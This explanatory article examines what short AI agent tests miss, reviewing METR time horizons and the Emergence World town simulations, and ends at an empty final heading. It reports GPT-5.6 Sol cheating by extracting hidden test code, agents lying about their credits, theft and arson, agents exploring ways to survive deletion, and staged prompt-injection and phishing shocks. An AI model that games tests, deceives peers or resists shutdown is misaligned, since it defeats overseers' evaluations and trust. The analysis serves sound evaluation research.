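# What short, isolated tests of AI agents can miss: behaviour under time, scarcity and social pressure

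## What do short tests of AI agents measure, and what might they miss?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, standing instructions and usually a memory, so that it can act over many steps. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and manage computer systems, and developers and outside evaluators test them before they are deployed. In most of these tests, one agent works alone on one bounded task for minutes or hours, gets a score, and starts the next task with nothing carried over from the last. Some researchers now argue that an agent can do well on any number of such tests and still behave differently once it runs for weeks, competes for resources and deals repeatedly with other agents.

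### How a model becomes an agent

An AI agent consists of a model and a program that evaluators call a scaffold. The model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text, and it retains nothing between calls. The scaffold sends the model instructions and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model returns text that names a tool and its inputs. The scaffold executes this tool call, which counts as one action. It then adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model submits its work or the run reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the word fragments in which developers count text.

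A model can take in only a limited amount of text per call, and this limit is called the context window. On a short task, everything the agent has done fits inside it. On a long one it may not, and the scaffold has to drop or condense the older material. Developers therefore give long-running agents a memory stored outside the model, which the agent writes to and later searches. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a simulated town of agents, describes three such stores: an automatic record of events with their times, a diary in which the agent periodically summarises itself, and a register of its relations with every other agent. An agent's behaviour on the tenth day thus depends partly on what went into its memory on the second, although the model itself has not changed.

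### One test, from prompt to reset

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests a new model. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix spurious failures. Then they run it on the real test set.

Suppose the task is to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. A skilled person needs about 45 minutes for such a task, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The agent starts in a fresh environment with written instructions, generally the same ones METR gives to the people it pays to attempt the task. It might inspect the data, write a training script, run it, hit an error, fix the script and submit the result. Software checks the submission against a criterion METR set in advance. METR has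 the agent attempt every task six times, each time from the starting state, and nothing carries over between runs. Automated tools and staff then look for runs in which the agent gamed the score, and human reviewers decide the doubtful cases.

The reset is useful because it makes the six runs separate trials, so an evaluator can compute a success rate from them. But it also removes lasting consequences. An agent that wastes its budget in one run has just as much to spend in the next, and an agent that cheats never meets anyone who remembers the cheating.

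### Capability and propensity

The classifier task measures a capability, which is what a system can do when it tries. A propensity is what a system tends to do when it has several options. If the answer file is left unprotected in the same environment, being able to find and copy it is a capability, while copying it when nobody suggested it reflects a propensity.

Capability and propensity require different evidence. One honest success shows that an agent can do something. Propensity is how often it does it, and that rate may change with the wording of the instructions, the size of the temptation or the presence of others, so a measurement from one setting may not hold in another. METR separates the two in its own work. In its summary of a pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) reports capability testing on five tasks over ten business days. It says the summary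 does not attempt to assess the model's alignment properties, which are roughly whether its aims and conduct are those its developer intended.

Short tests can still reveal bad conduct. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. These bounded, single-agent tasks exposed a propensity to cheat, though METR cautions that the scaffold's prompts can also influence the rate. Whether a rate found in these conditions, high or low, holds in others is an open question.

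### The time horizon, and what it leaves out

METR's best-known measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs for it, that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For each model it then fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time. One can write the curve as

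p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) the model's chance of completing it, h the 50% horizon and b a positive number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. When t equals h the chance is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h / 4^(1/b). If b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of two.

The 2025 paper put the best models of its day, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours by February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite. The Decoder reports that this was because only five of the 228 tasks were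 that long.

METR has since extended the suite in an update published on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff found none of the designs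 useful.

Time horizons are only rough measures, even of capability. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the spread between people, would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant tested. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

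A 16-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, and METR explicitly rejects reading it as 16 hours of unattended work by the agent. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a long horizon can come from quite short runs. METR estimates that the thousand or so runs of a full evaluation on its earlier suite could in theory finish in about a day, which means no single run in that plan lasts much longer than that.

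The horizon also doesn't measure how an agent behaves while it works. If the scoring software checks only the final product, an agent that asks before deleting a colleague's files gets the same horizon as one that completes the same tasks but deletes the files without asking. Conduct affects the horizon only when METR decides how to score a run in which the model cheated. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that decision moved the estimate from 11.3 hours to over 270, and METR endorsed neither figure. The tasks are self-contained, so they give an agent few chances to treat other agents well or badly.

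### The argument against relying on short tests

Akkil and colleagues compare most evaluations of agents to exams. Their case against relying on them has four steps:

1. Tests are brief and solitary, and nothing the agent gains or loses outlasts them.
2. Many deployments will be long, and the agents in them will share an environment and sometimes compete in it.
3. An agent's conduct may depend on those differences.
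4. A pass on the test may therefore not carry over to the deployment.

Akkil and colleagues' description of the tests is broadly fair. They cite, among others, SWE-bench, in which agents repair faults in real software, and OSWorld, in which they operate a computer, and classify both as short tests of a single agent's capability. Their description of deployment fits a fleet of customer-service agents that runs for months better than it fits a coding agent that fixes one fault and stops. The argument has little force for the coding agent, because its work is fairly similar to a short test.

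The argument depends mainly on the claim that an agent's conduct varies with its setting. Akkil and colleagues name several ways this could happen: context accumulates, the agent's memory drifts away from what happened, and other agents react to what it does. Small biases in its choice of tools or its tolerance of risk could then compound into behavioural drift, a change in conduct during a run even though the model and its standing instructions stay the same. These mechanisms are plausible, but that does not establish how large their effects are, or even their direction. Other agents might restrain a reckless one, and a long memory might make an agent more careful.

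There is already some evidence that agents' capability on tests carries over poorly to real work. Lee observes that benchmark tasks are well-defined and easily verified, while workplace tasks are connected to other tasks, involve other people and change as the work goes on. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's November 2026 account of its internal measurements, reports that its agents succeeded unaided on 46% of real research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Those tasks are far shorter than a working week. The comparison with METR's results is loose, since METR times people who come to a task without background and OpenAI's rates are estimates over a different mix of work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, offers a reasonable explanation for part of the gap, which is that designers tend to choose clear-cut tasks if a machine must be able to mark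 the test. A similar selection could affect tests of conduct, because a designer who needs a clear verdict within the hour will leave out situations that take weeks to develop. Whether this omission matters as much for conduct as it seems to for capability is an empirical question.

The four steps show a gap in the evidence, but they do not imply that agents get worse with time. Akkil and colleagues go further and conclude that safety analysis should cover the whole deployed system, including the agents, their environment and the feedback between them, rather than the model alone. That conclusion needs more support, because analysing the whole system is worth the extra work only if the surroundings substantially change how agents behave.

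The proponents do not want to abolish short tests. Akkil and colleagues call the existing benchmarks complementary to their simulation, and on the project's web page, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company where they work describes traditional benchmarks as good at what they measure. There is also an asymmetry in favour of the short test. An agent that breaks a rule within ten minutes has given its evaluators a reason to worry, and they need no fortnight of simulation to confirm it. The dispute concerns only how much comfort to take from a pass. (Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can weaken the comfort from a long test as well as from a short one.)

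### Three properties that a test can change separately

Short tests of AI agents are usually also isolated and unpressured, so the three properties are easy to mistake for one. For example, an agent might handle refund requests under a rule that a human must approve any refund above 100 dollars. In an ordinary test, it answers one request and then starts afresh.

An evaluator could make this test longer by having the agent handle two thousand requests in a single run, still alone and with its memory intact. If the agent were reset after each request, the evaluator would only be repeating the same short test two thousand times. The evaluator could instead keep the single request and add a second agent that openly ignores the limit. A third option is to leave the agent alone with its one request and add pressure, meaning a feature of the situation that makes breaking rules useful to the agent's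 goal, such as a warning that the operator will replace it if customer ratings fall.

Each of the three properties can be present or absent, so there are eight possible tests. The ordinary benchmark has none of the properties. Emergence World had all three, with ten agents that had to earn energy to survive over fifteen days. If agents behave differently in the two, evaluators cannot tell whether time, company, scarcity or some combination of them caused the difference. To find out, they need the tests in between, several of which are easy to run, since a threat fits into one prompt and two agents can meet for ten minutes.

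### Earlier simulated societies

Researchers had built societies of agents before, mainly to see whether lifelike social behaviour would appear. In 2023 Park and colleagues at Stanford created Smallville, a small simulated town whose inhabitants stored memories, scored them by importance and periodically reflected on them. Akkil and colleagues say it ran for one to seven simulated days, while Emergence AI's web page gives 48-hour windows. In 2024 the company Altera AI's Project Sid put large populations of agents in the video game Minecraft, where they took up specialised roles and spread cultural norms, including a religion. It ran for four hours of real time, or twelve days inside the game. Each project used models from a single vendor, so neither could show how agents built on one company's model behave among agents built on another's.

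## What happened when ten agents shared a simulated town for fifteen days?

Emergence AI designed its simulation to compare how different models behave in the same town, which Smallville and Project Sid could not do. In the spring of 2026, Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town for fifteen days, with ten agents in each. Four towns each used a single model: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. By the end, one town had a long constitution and no crime, another had hundreds of crimes, and two had no living agents.

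### How the town worked

At the start of each turn, an agent received a prompt describing its role, memories, relationships, needs and finances, as well as where the other residents were and the weather in New York. It had more than 120 tools, many of which worked only in certain places. For instance, an agent had to go to the library to do research.

Each agent had an energy level that fell constantly, and it died if the level reached zero. To recharge, it needed ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more in a periodic grant contest, where agents presented their achievements and voted on who deserved the money. It could also ask for credits as a gift or steal them. A successful thief took all of the victim's credits, up to ten.

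The agents also made their own laws. A proposal passed when 70% of them supported it. The proposer counted as a supporter, so a proposal needed six more votes while all ten agents were alive. A passed proposal could amend the constitution, move credits, create a new agent or delete an existing one.

Akkil and colleagues gave the agents tools for punching, stealing and arson, and stated in each tool's description that the act was criminal. They wanted to see whether agents would use these tools and how the others would respond. Their crime indicator is the number of these acts that succeeded. It is one of eleven indicators, which they report separately because a town could do well on one and badly on another.

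### How each town fared

The crime figures below come from a blog post that Akkil and colleagues wrote for the company, and the survival and deception figures come from their paper. The voting figures come from *Five Worlds, Five Fates* by Tyl (2026), who read them off the company's chart.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes and proposals | Votes in favour | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
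| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 on 58 | 98% | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 161 on 26 | 73% | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 178 on 59 | 63% | 12 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 35 on 10 | 80% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 on 2 | none cast | 0 |

The Claude agents passed twelve measures within the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a requirement that public research claims be testable. By the end they had added 32 articles to the constitution. Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, and the agents had instructions not to vote for everything. But the voting rules may have inflated the Claude agents' 98% approval rate. A proposal passed automatically with its sixth vote in favour, and the Claude agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal. If voting closed once a proposal passed, the remaining agents usually had no chance to vote, and they might have objected.

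The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, and on that measure alone their town would rank just behind Claude's. But they all died within seven days because they neglected the actions needed to survive. They made two proposals and never voted.

The Grok agents died out after about four days. Violence could not kill them directly, because agents in this simulation died only when their energy ran out or the others voted to delete them. One Grok agent told its neighbours that it was dying and needed one more credit, but it already held about 15 and never recharged. Some of the Grok agents may therefore have died because they neglected their energy, much as the GPT-5-mini agents did. Akkil and colleagues do not break the deaths down by cause.

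All ten Gemini agents survived, and together they committed 683 crimes. Akkil and colleagues call the Gemini town a "shared hallucination" because the agents kept up elaborate stories that did not match the state of the simulation. In the mixed town, three agents survived, including both Claude agents.

The blog post gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's table of crimes by agent adds up to 237. Akkil and colleagues include intimidation in the crime indicator in the code repository's readme, while the paper's definition covers only punches, thefts and arson. This difference does not readily explain the gap, because the paper's table also includes at least one act of intimidation. The paper also has two figures for the fires set by an agent called Flora, 28 in the table and 56 in an appendix. Akkil and colleagues announce the release of the logs in the paper, but in June the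 readme still listed the tool-call data as coming soon, and outsiders cannot count the crimes themselves without it.

The paper and the blog post also differ on the mixed town's politics. In the paper, approval was close to 55%, and Akkil and colleagues see anything lower as a sign of gridlock. In the blog post, it was within the healthy range of 55% to 85%, which Tyl's figure of 63% supports. According to the paper, the mixed town also had the highest participation of the five. It had the most proposals, by one, but agents in the Claude town cast nearly twice as many votes.

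Akkil and colleagues conclude that outcomes cluster around a few distinct end states, but five towns with five different labels cannot show clustering. The researchers also chose the labels themselves and did not always follow their own rubric. It defines collapse as fewer than half of the agents still operating. Three towns meet that definition, but the researchers labelled only Grok's a collapse.

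### Lies about money

Each crime required its own tool, so it left a clear record. Lies were harder to count because agents told them in ordinary speech. Akkil and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen all 70,489 actions from the five towns for possible deceptions. They then checked each flagged action against the simulation's records, including a ledger of every credit transfer.

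The Claude town had the most confirmed deceptions. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent it one, when it had credits to spend according to the ledger. The prompt displayed an agent's balance at every turn, so these were probably not honest mistakes. Another 11 flags came from two declared experiments, in which agents spread claims they knew were false to see how the others would react. Akkil and colleagues set these aside because it is debatable whether an announced experiment counts as a violation.

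The 29 deception flags don't make the Claude agents the most dishonest. A plea sent to five neighbours counts as five deceptions, and Akkil and colleagues estimate that the flags came from about six episodes. The Claude agents also had fifteen days in which to lie, while the Grok agents had about four. The flags still matter because the town's crime count was zero, so an evaluator who had counted only punches, thefts and fires would have found nothing wrong.

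In the mixed town, only 12 of the 28 flags held up when checked against the records. Seven were wrong, and nine concerned claims that no record could settle. In the Gemini town, five of the 16 flags held up. A common error was to flag true accusations as fabrications. For example, one agent was flagged for complaining that a neighbour had robbed it and set a fire, though both had happened. This matters for evaluators who use one model to judge the conduct of others, because such an error counts honest reports of misconduct as misconduct.

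Even the confirmed cases need some care, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. One agent announced a payment two seconds after the transfer had failed, which could have been a mistake. Akkil and colleagues separately count as misinformation a claim about a resident named Lux, who did not exist. But the town hall software had marked a proposal to create Lux as implemented, so the other agents had some reason to believe Lux existed. The breakdown of the 12 deceptions by model adds up to 13. All four flags against the mixed town's Claude agents were false alarms.

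Agents offered corrupt deals far more often than they completed them. The Grok agents offered about 25 vote trades and five bribes. Across all the towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes.

### Mira and Flora

In the study's best-known episode, an agent named Mira voted for its own deletion. In their blog post, Akkil and colleagues call this a milestone for research on groups of agents. They report that Mira cast the deciding vote after the town's government and Mira's relationship had broken down, and that it described the vote in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". According to ThePrint, Mira and Flora, the other agent in the relationship, had registered each other as romantic partners, and they set fire to the town hall, the pier and an office tower because the town's government dismayed them.

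The episode more likely took place in the mixed town than in the Gemini town, where Tyl places it. Tyl's placement does not fit the published results, in which all ten agents in the Gemini town survived and no town ever gained a new agent. Every town had the same cast, including Mira and Flora. In the mixed town, both also ran on Gemini, and they committed most of the crimes.

Tyl writes that the two became a couple without any instruction, but the simulation made it easy. Romantic partner was one of twenty labels that an agent could give to another, and the prompt urged agents to hug, kiss and flirt because such acts are more memorable than words. The arson tool came with advice to use it only for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A language model that has to write such a character's diary may well produce a tragic romance. That explanation seems at least as likely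 as a real preference for deletion, but a single episode can't show which is right.

The same applies to Mira's attempts to find out whether its billboard posts could influence the humans watching. Akkil and colleagues emphasise that they did not program this behaviour, but Mira's role was behaviour analyst, with instructions to run social experiments and influence others, and every agent's prompt mentioned secrets to uncover in the town "and beyond".

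### What the agents' instructions asked for

The instructions are also relevant to the violence. Each agent had to maintain its influence as well as its energy. Its prompt listed several ways to maintain influence, such as getting proposals accepted, writing good blog posts or asserting social dominance through physical acts. The examples of physical acts included punching, intimidation and hugging. The next sentence in the prompt was a reminder that physical violence is criminal.

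Several roles also encouraged conflict. Anchor was called a conflict mediator, but its job was to manufacture conflict, through physical confrontation if necessary. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, was instructed to take what it could and use information as leverage. Flora, the resource strategist, was allowed to use its money to destabilise rivals. In the Grok town, Blackbox threw the first punch, hitting Anchor, who hit back at once.

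The prohibitions were weaker than Akkil and colleagues' summary suggests. They write that every agent received explicit rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, partly through the constitution. But none of the five articles in the constitution they reprint forbids any of these acts. The bans on violence and theft are in the prompt, next to the passages that introduce those acts, and the ban on arson is in the tool's description. Nothing they reprint forbids lying, and they define soft violations, which include deception, as acts that break no explicit rule. So the Claude agents were dishonest when they pretended to be poor, but they probably broke none of the town's rules.

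Akkil and colleagues can fairly reply that the prompts and roles were the same in every town. Ten Claude agents read the same invitation to assert dominance and never threw a punch. The instructions alone therefore can't explain why the Grok town had 183 crimes and the Claude town had none. (The prompts did differ in one line, which told each agent what model it ran on. An agent might conceivably act up to its model's reputation.)

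But the instructions do affect what the absolute numbers mean. An agent that punches a neighbour after reading that punching can raise its influence has handled conflicting instructions badly. That is worrying, since real instructions often conflict too, but it is a weaker finding than agents turning violent of their own accord. The same models might have fought far less under a plain ban. Akkil and colleagues don't report testing this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

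### Whether it took fifteen days

Most of the violence could have appeared in a short simulation. In the Grok town, the first theft came a little over an hour after the first punch, and five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day. An evaluator could have seen this in an afternoon, but only by testing more than one agent together, since an agent on its own has no one to attack.

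In their blog post, Akkil and colleagues claim that agent societies reach tipping points at which they suddenly collapse. Tyl describes two quiet days in the Grok town, followed by an exponential spike. The classifier's daily flags show a different pattern, with no quiet period at the start. There were 51 flags on the first day, between 71 and 100 on each of the next four, and 15 on the last. The flags span six calendar dates, so "four days" is approximate. They also include failed attempts and mere mentions of crimes, so the curve for successful crimes may look different.

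According to the paper, the towns had diverged within the first week, and their final labels were essentially fixed by then. Akkil and colleagues see this as good news because it suggests that operators could predict from early data where a group of agents is heading. But it also weakens the case for a fifteen-day test. If one week is enough to tell the towns apart, the second is useful only if it reveals something else.

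The classifier's 29 flags in the Claude town all came on or after the tenth day, though it failed to read up to 200 earlier actions. In a one-week run, it would have found no deception there. In the Gemini town, flags rose from an average of 37 a day over the first eight dates to 80 a day over the last nine. These two patterns are the study's best evidence that length matters, but neither is conclusive. The Claude agents may have begun to lie because credits had become scarce, in which case a short test that starts an agent with little energy might produce the same lies. The Gemini agents may simply have taken more actions per day in the second half, a number that Akkil and colleagues do not report.

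### The mixed town and normative drift

The study's most widely repeated claim, that badly behaved agents can corrupt a well-behaved one, comes from the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues use the term normative drift for a shift in an agent's conduct towards the norms of the agents around it. To look for it, they compare the share of each model's actions that broke the rules in its own town and in the mixed one.

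| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Public discussion has focused on the last row. Akkil and colleagues write in their blog post that Claude agents adopted coercive tactics when they shared a town with agents running on other models, and suggest that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. ThePrint quotes a Reddit user who claimed to be on the team as saying that the Claude models resorted to theft and intimidation in that town. Tyl concludes that the well-behaved Claude agents picked up bad habits from the others.

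The two Claude agents committed only three violations in 8,168 actions. The risk researcher Kade committed all three, in 4,122 actions. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, and on the tenth day Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed no violations. On the twelfth day it published a statistical analysis of aggression in the town, and it also built a brick monument to the dead.

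Retaliation describes Kade's conduct better than drift does. An agent that had taken on the norms of a lawless town would probably have robbed agents that had done it no harm, or kept robbing Flora, and Kade did neither. Kade's clean record in the Claude town is consistent with retaliation, because nobody there burned its house down. An evaluator could separate the two explanations fairly easily by giving a fresh Claude agent a memory of the fires and an opportunity to rob the arsonist, then seeing whether it does so without having lived through ten days of disorder.

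Three violations are also too few to show that the rate changed. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town and 4,122 in the mixed one, so a single episode of misconduct occurring at random among them would have a 69% chance of being in the mixed town.

The Grok agents changed far more, and for the better. In the mixed town they committed ten violations in 2,277 actions, about a tenth of the rate in their own town. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to a law-abiding majority restraining them, but they also praise the Claude agents for their scholarly habits amid a "high-violation majority" in the same town. Flora and Mira committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes, so most agents were fairly law-abiding.

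Peer influence is a plausible explanation for the change in the Grok agents, but the roles they filled may also have mattered. Grok filled all ten roles in its own town and only three in the mixed one. The conflict mediator and the resource strategist, who both joined in the Grok town's first fights, ran on Gemini in the mixed town. Violence among the Grok agents also tended to run in chains of retaliation, so with fewer agents ready to hit back, a punch may have led to fewer further punches even if no agent's norms had changed.

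Akkil and colleagues argue that rule-breaking rates depend on the model and not the role. They cite Kade, which broke the rules in 0.07% of its actions when it ran on Claude and in 3.6% when it ran on Grok in the Grok town. This shows that the model matters, or at least the model and its surroundings together, but it doesn't show that the role makes no difference. Anchor is better evidence for their claim, because its role most openly invited confrontation, yet it committed only three violations in the mixed town.

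The rates themselves are also in some doubt. At 4.6%, the Grok town's 183 crimes imply about 4,000 actions. The same arithmetic gives about 13,000 actions for the Gemini town and 500 for the GPT-5-mini town, and the mixed town had roughly 17,000. That leaves about 36,000 of the five towns' 70,489 actions for the Claude town, twice as many as one would expect from Kade's 1,826. The totals fit much better if Akkil and colleagues calculated the single-model rates from the classifier's raw flags and the mixed-town rates from successful crimes. If so, a like-for-like comparison would show the Grok rate falling from about 2% in the single-model town to 0.4% in the mixed town, and the Gemini rate rising slightly instead of falling. The Grok agents would still improve, but by about half as much. This reconstruction relies on rounded figures and could prove wrong when checked against the full logs.

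As further evidence, Akkil and colleagues report that crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off. They suggest that the population may have begun to restrain itself. But according to their own blog post, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, and those deaths are enough to explain the change.

The mixed town therefore provides some evidence that living with other models changes how agents behave, mostly by making them more restrained, but very little evidence that a few bad agents corrupt the good ones. The models' behaviour did not converge much either. After up to fifteen days together, the Gemini agents had still broken the rules about a hundred times as often as the Claude agents.

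### How much one run per town can support

All these figures come from a single run of each town. The agents in a town react to one another, so their thousands of actions aren't independent. One early punch can set off dozens more. The sample size for a claim about how a town of Grok agents behaves is therefore closer to one than to thousands.

Akkil and colleagues can reply that they ran each configuration several times and found that the numbers varied but the general character of each town stayed the same. If every Claude town was peaceful and every Grok town collapsed, the contrast probably isn't due to chance. The reply would be stronger if they had reported the number of runs and the range of results. It also supports the mixed-town findings much less, because these depend on details that could easily differ between runs, such as whether Flora burns down Kade's house.

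The choice of models limits the results further. Akkil and colleagues used cheaper variants because ten agents running for fifteen days make many model calls. They describe the four models as matched by cost, but the match is rough. Claude Sonnet is the middle model in Anthropic's range, above the smaller Haiku, while the version of Grok they used did not reason step by step before acting. The readme lists stronger models for a second season, including a reasoning version of Grok.

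For these reasons, Akkil and colleagues say they are not ranking the models or making causal claims about them. Their definition of the crime indicator is not fully consistent with this, because it attributes a high count under identical rules to the model. That inference is reasonable for the four single-model towns if it is confined to this town and these prompts. They should have applied the same caution to normative drift.

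Much of the press coverage dropped the caveats. The headline of *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) ranks Claude as the safest model. *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), in the Indian science magazine Shaastra, says the result was chaos every time, which is not true of the Claude town. The OECD's international monitor of AI incidents and hazards lists the simulation under the title *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), although the fires were all virtual. The entry's summary is AI-generated.

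Emergence AI, which Angelo describes as an enterprise AI startup, also has a commercial interest in how people read the study. In their blog post, Akkil and colleagues conclude that training alone cannot reliably constrain agents and that future systems will need formally verified safety architectures, in which a separate program checks that certain conditions hold before allowing a tool call. The idea is sensible, since an agent cannot burn down a building if the program blocks the call, but the study did not test it. Every agent in all five towns had access to the criminal tools, and the Claude agents went fifteen days without using them. The paper's argument for verification rests mostly on other researchers' mathematical results about the limits of training and filtering against adversarial prompts.

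## What did the second town simulation, with staged shocks, find?

Emergence AI released a second study, Emergence World 2, on 15 September 2026. It used newer models and a fuller economy, and the researchers staged emergencies in the towns. Some agents believed false claims without checking them, voted to remove a fellow agent and coined expressions that outsiders struggled to follow. The evidence for these shared expressions is good. The company's executive chair, Satya Nitta, says that agents were also hiding their intentions, but that claim rests largely on one episode that outsiders cannot yet check.

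### What changed from the first study

Press accounts differ on the number of worlds. Barkley (2026) reports seven in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты»*, which draws on the company's full report, describes eight, each starting with ten agents. Barkley probably left out the one world that mixed models. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) lists the models in both studies.

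| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 5 | 8 |
| Agents at the start | 50 | 80 |
| Planned length | 15 days | 16 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok 4.3 |
| Other single-model worlds | None | Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Mistral Medium 3.5 |
| Reported runs of each world | 1 | 1 |

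Running the eight worlds took more than 850,000 model calls and close to 50 billion tokens, according to SmarterArticles. That is an average of just under 59,000 tokens per call, most of them presumably in the prompt the agent read before acting. The agents also had a central bank, a market for attention and a reputation system.

The models, the economy and the emergencies all changed between the two studies, so it is hard to say what caused any difference in the results. Nitta told La Nación (*En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*) that the most obvious misconduct disappeared with the more capable models and that more insidious behaviour took its place. Better models could explain this, but so could the reputation system, which gives an agent a reason to avoid open misconduct. Some obvious misconduct must have remained, because Barkley lists theft among the results.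 Any comparison of violence also depends on whether the prompts still presented punching as a way to gain influence. The configuration files for both studies are public, so outsiders can check this.

The Grok world died out on the fourth day, La Nación reports, much as the Grok town had in the spring. This makes it less likely that the first collapse was a fluke, although two runs with different versions of a model are not a proper replication.

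Qwen and DeepSeek agents used the central bank more than the others and saved more cautiously, and they kept these habits in the mixed world, where they lived among agents running on other models. This suggests that peers had little influence on how they handled money. The Grok agents in the first study, however, had behaved quite differently in a mixed group. Perhaps peers affect violence more than saving, because an agent is more likely to respond to a punch than to a bank deposit.

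### The staged shocks

In their paper on the first study, Akkil and colleagues had already described shocks as a feature of the platform. Researchers can make one agent turn malicious or impersonate another. They can send agents phishing messages, which trick a reader into giving something away, or prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that an agent reads. They can also change the world for every agent, for example by making resources scarce. According to Barkley, the second study included phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns.

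In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without verifying it and voted to "kill" another agent. If the first study's 70% rule still applied and the vote passed, one gullible agent could not have caused the result alone. A group can easily make this mistake when its members treat repetition as confirmation. An agent that hears an accusation from three neighbours may think it has three witnesses, even if all three got the story from the same message.

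In another case, agents believed that humans might shut the experiment down and explored ways to survive deletion. Barkley doesn't say how far they got, so this could mean anything from a worried conversation to an attempt to copy themselves elsewhere. If the prompts again told agents to keep up their energy, their interest in survival came partly from the researchers' instructions.

Researchers can measure the effect of a shock by comparing the agents' conduct before and after it. Suppose agents pass on unverified claims in 10% of their messages before a misinformation campaign and 30% after it. The campaign may have caused some of that 20-point rise, but some might have happened anyway as the agents grew poorer or came to trust one another. Researchers could separate the two by running a second copy of the world with the same model and no campaign. If the rate in that copy rose from 10%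 to 25% over the same days, the campaign would account for only 5 of the 20 points.

Barkley mentions no world that ran without shocks, and the worlds would make poor controls for one another because each ran on a different model or mix of models. The lack of a control matters less for reactions that are impossible without the shock. An agent can't fall for a phishing message unless someone sends one, so one case is enough to show that it can happen. A vote to remove an agent is harder to attribute to a shock, because Mira's town held one in the first study without a staged shock.

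Akkil and colleagues say shocks should reveal whether a compromise spreads, how the population detects it and recovers, and where the tipping points lie. Barkley reports incidents but no rates, and answering those questions requires counts, such as how many agents repeated a false claim and how many hours passed before one of them checked it.

The shocks could also have tested whether long runs are necessary. A phishing message fits into a ten-minute test, so staging one in a sixteen-day run adds something only if agents that have lived together for a while respond differently from agents that have just met. Researchers could check this by staging the same shock on day two in one copy of a world and on day twelve in another.

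### How the agents' language changed

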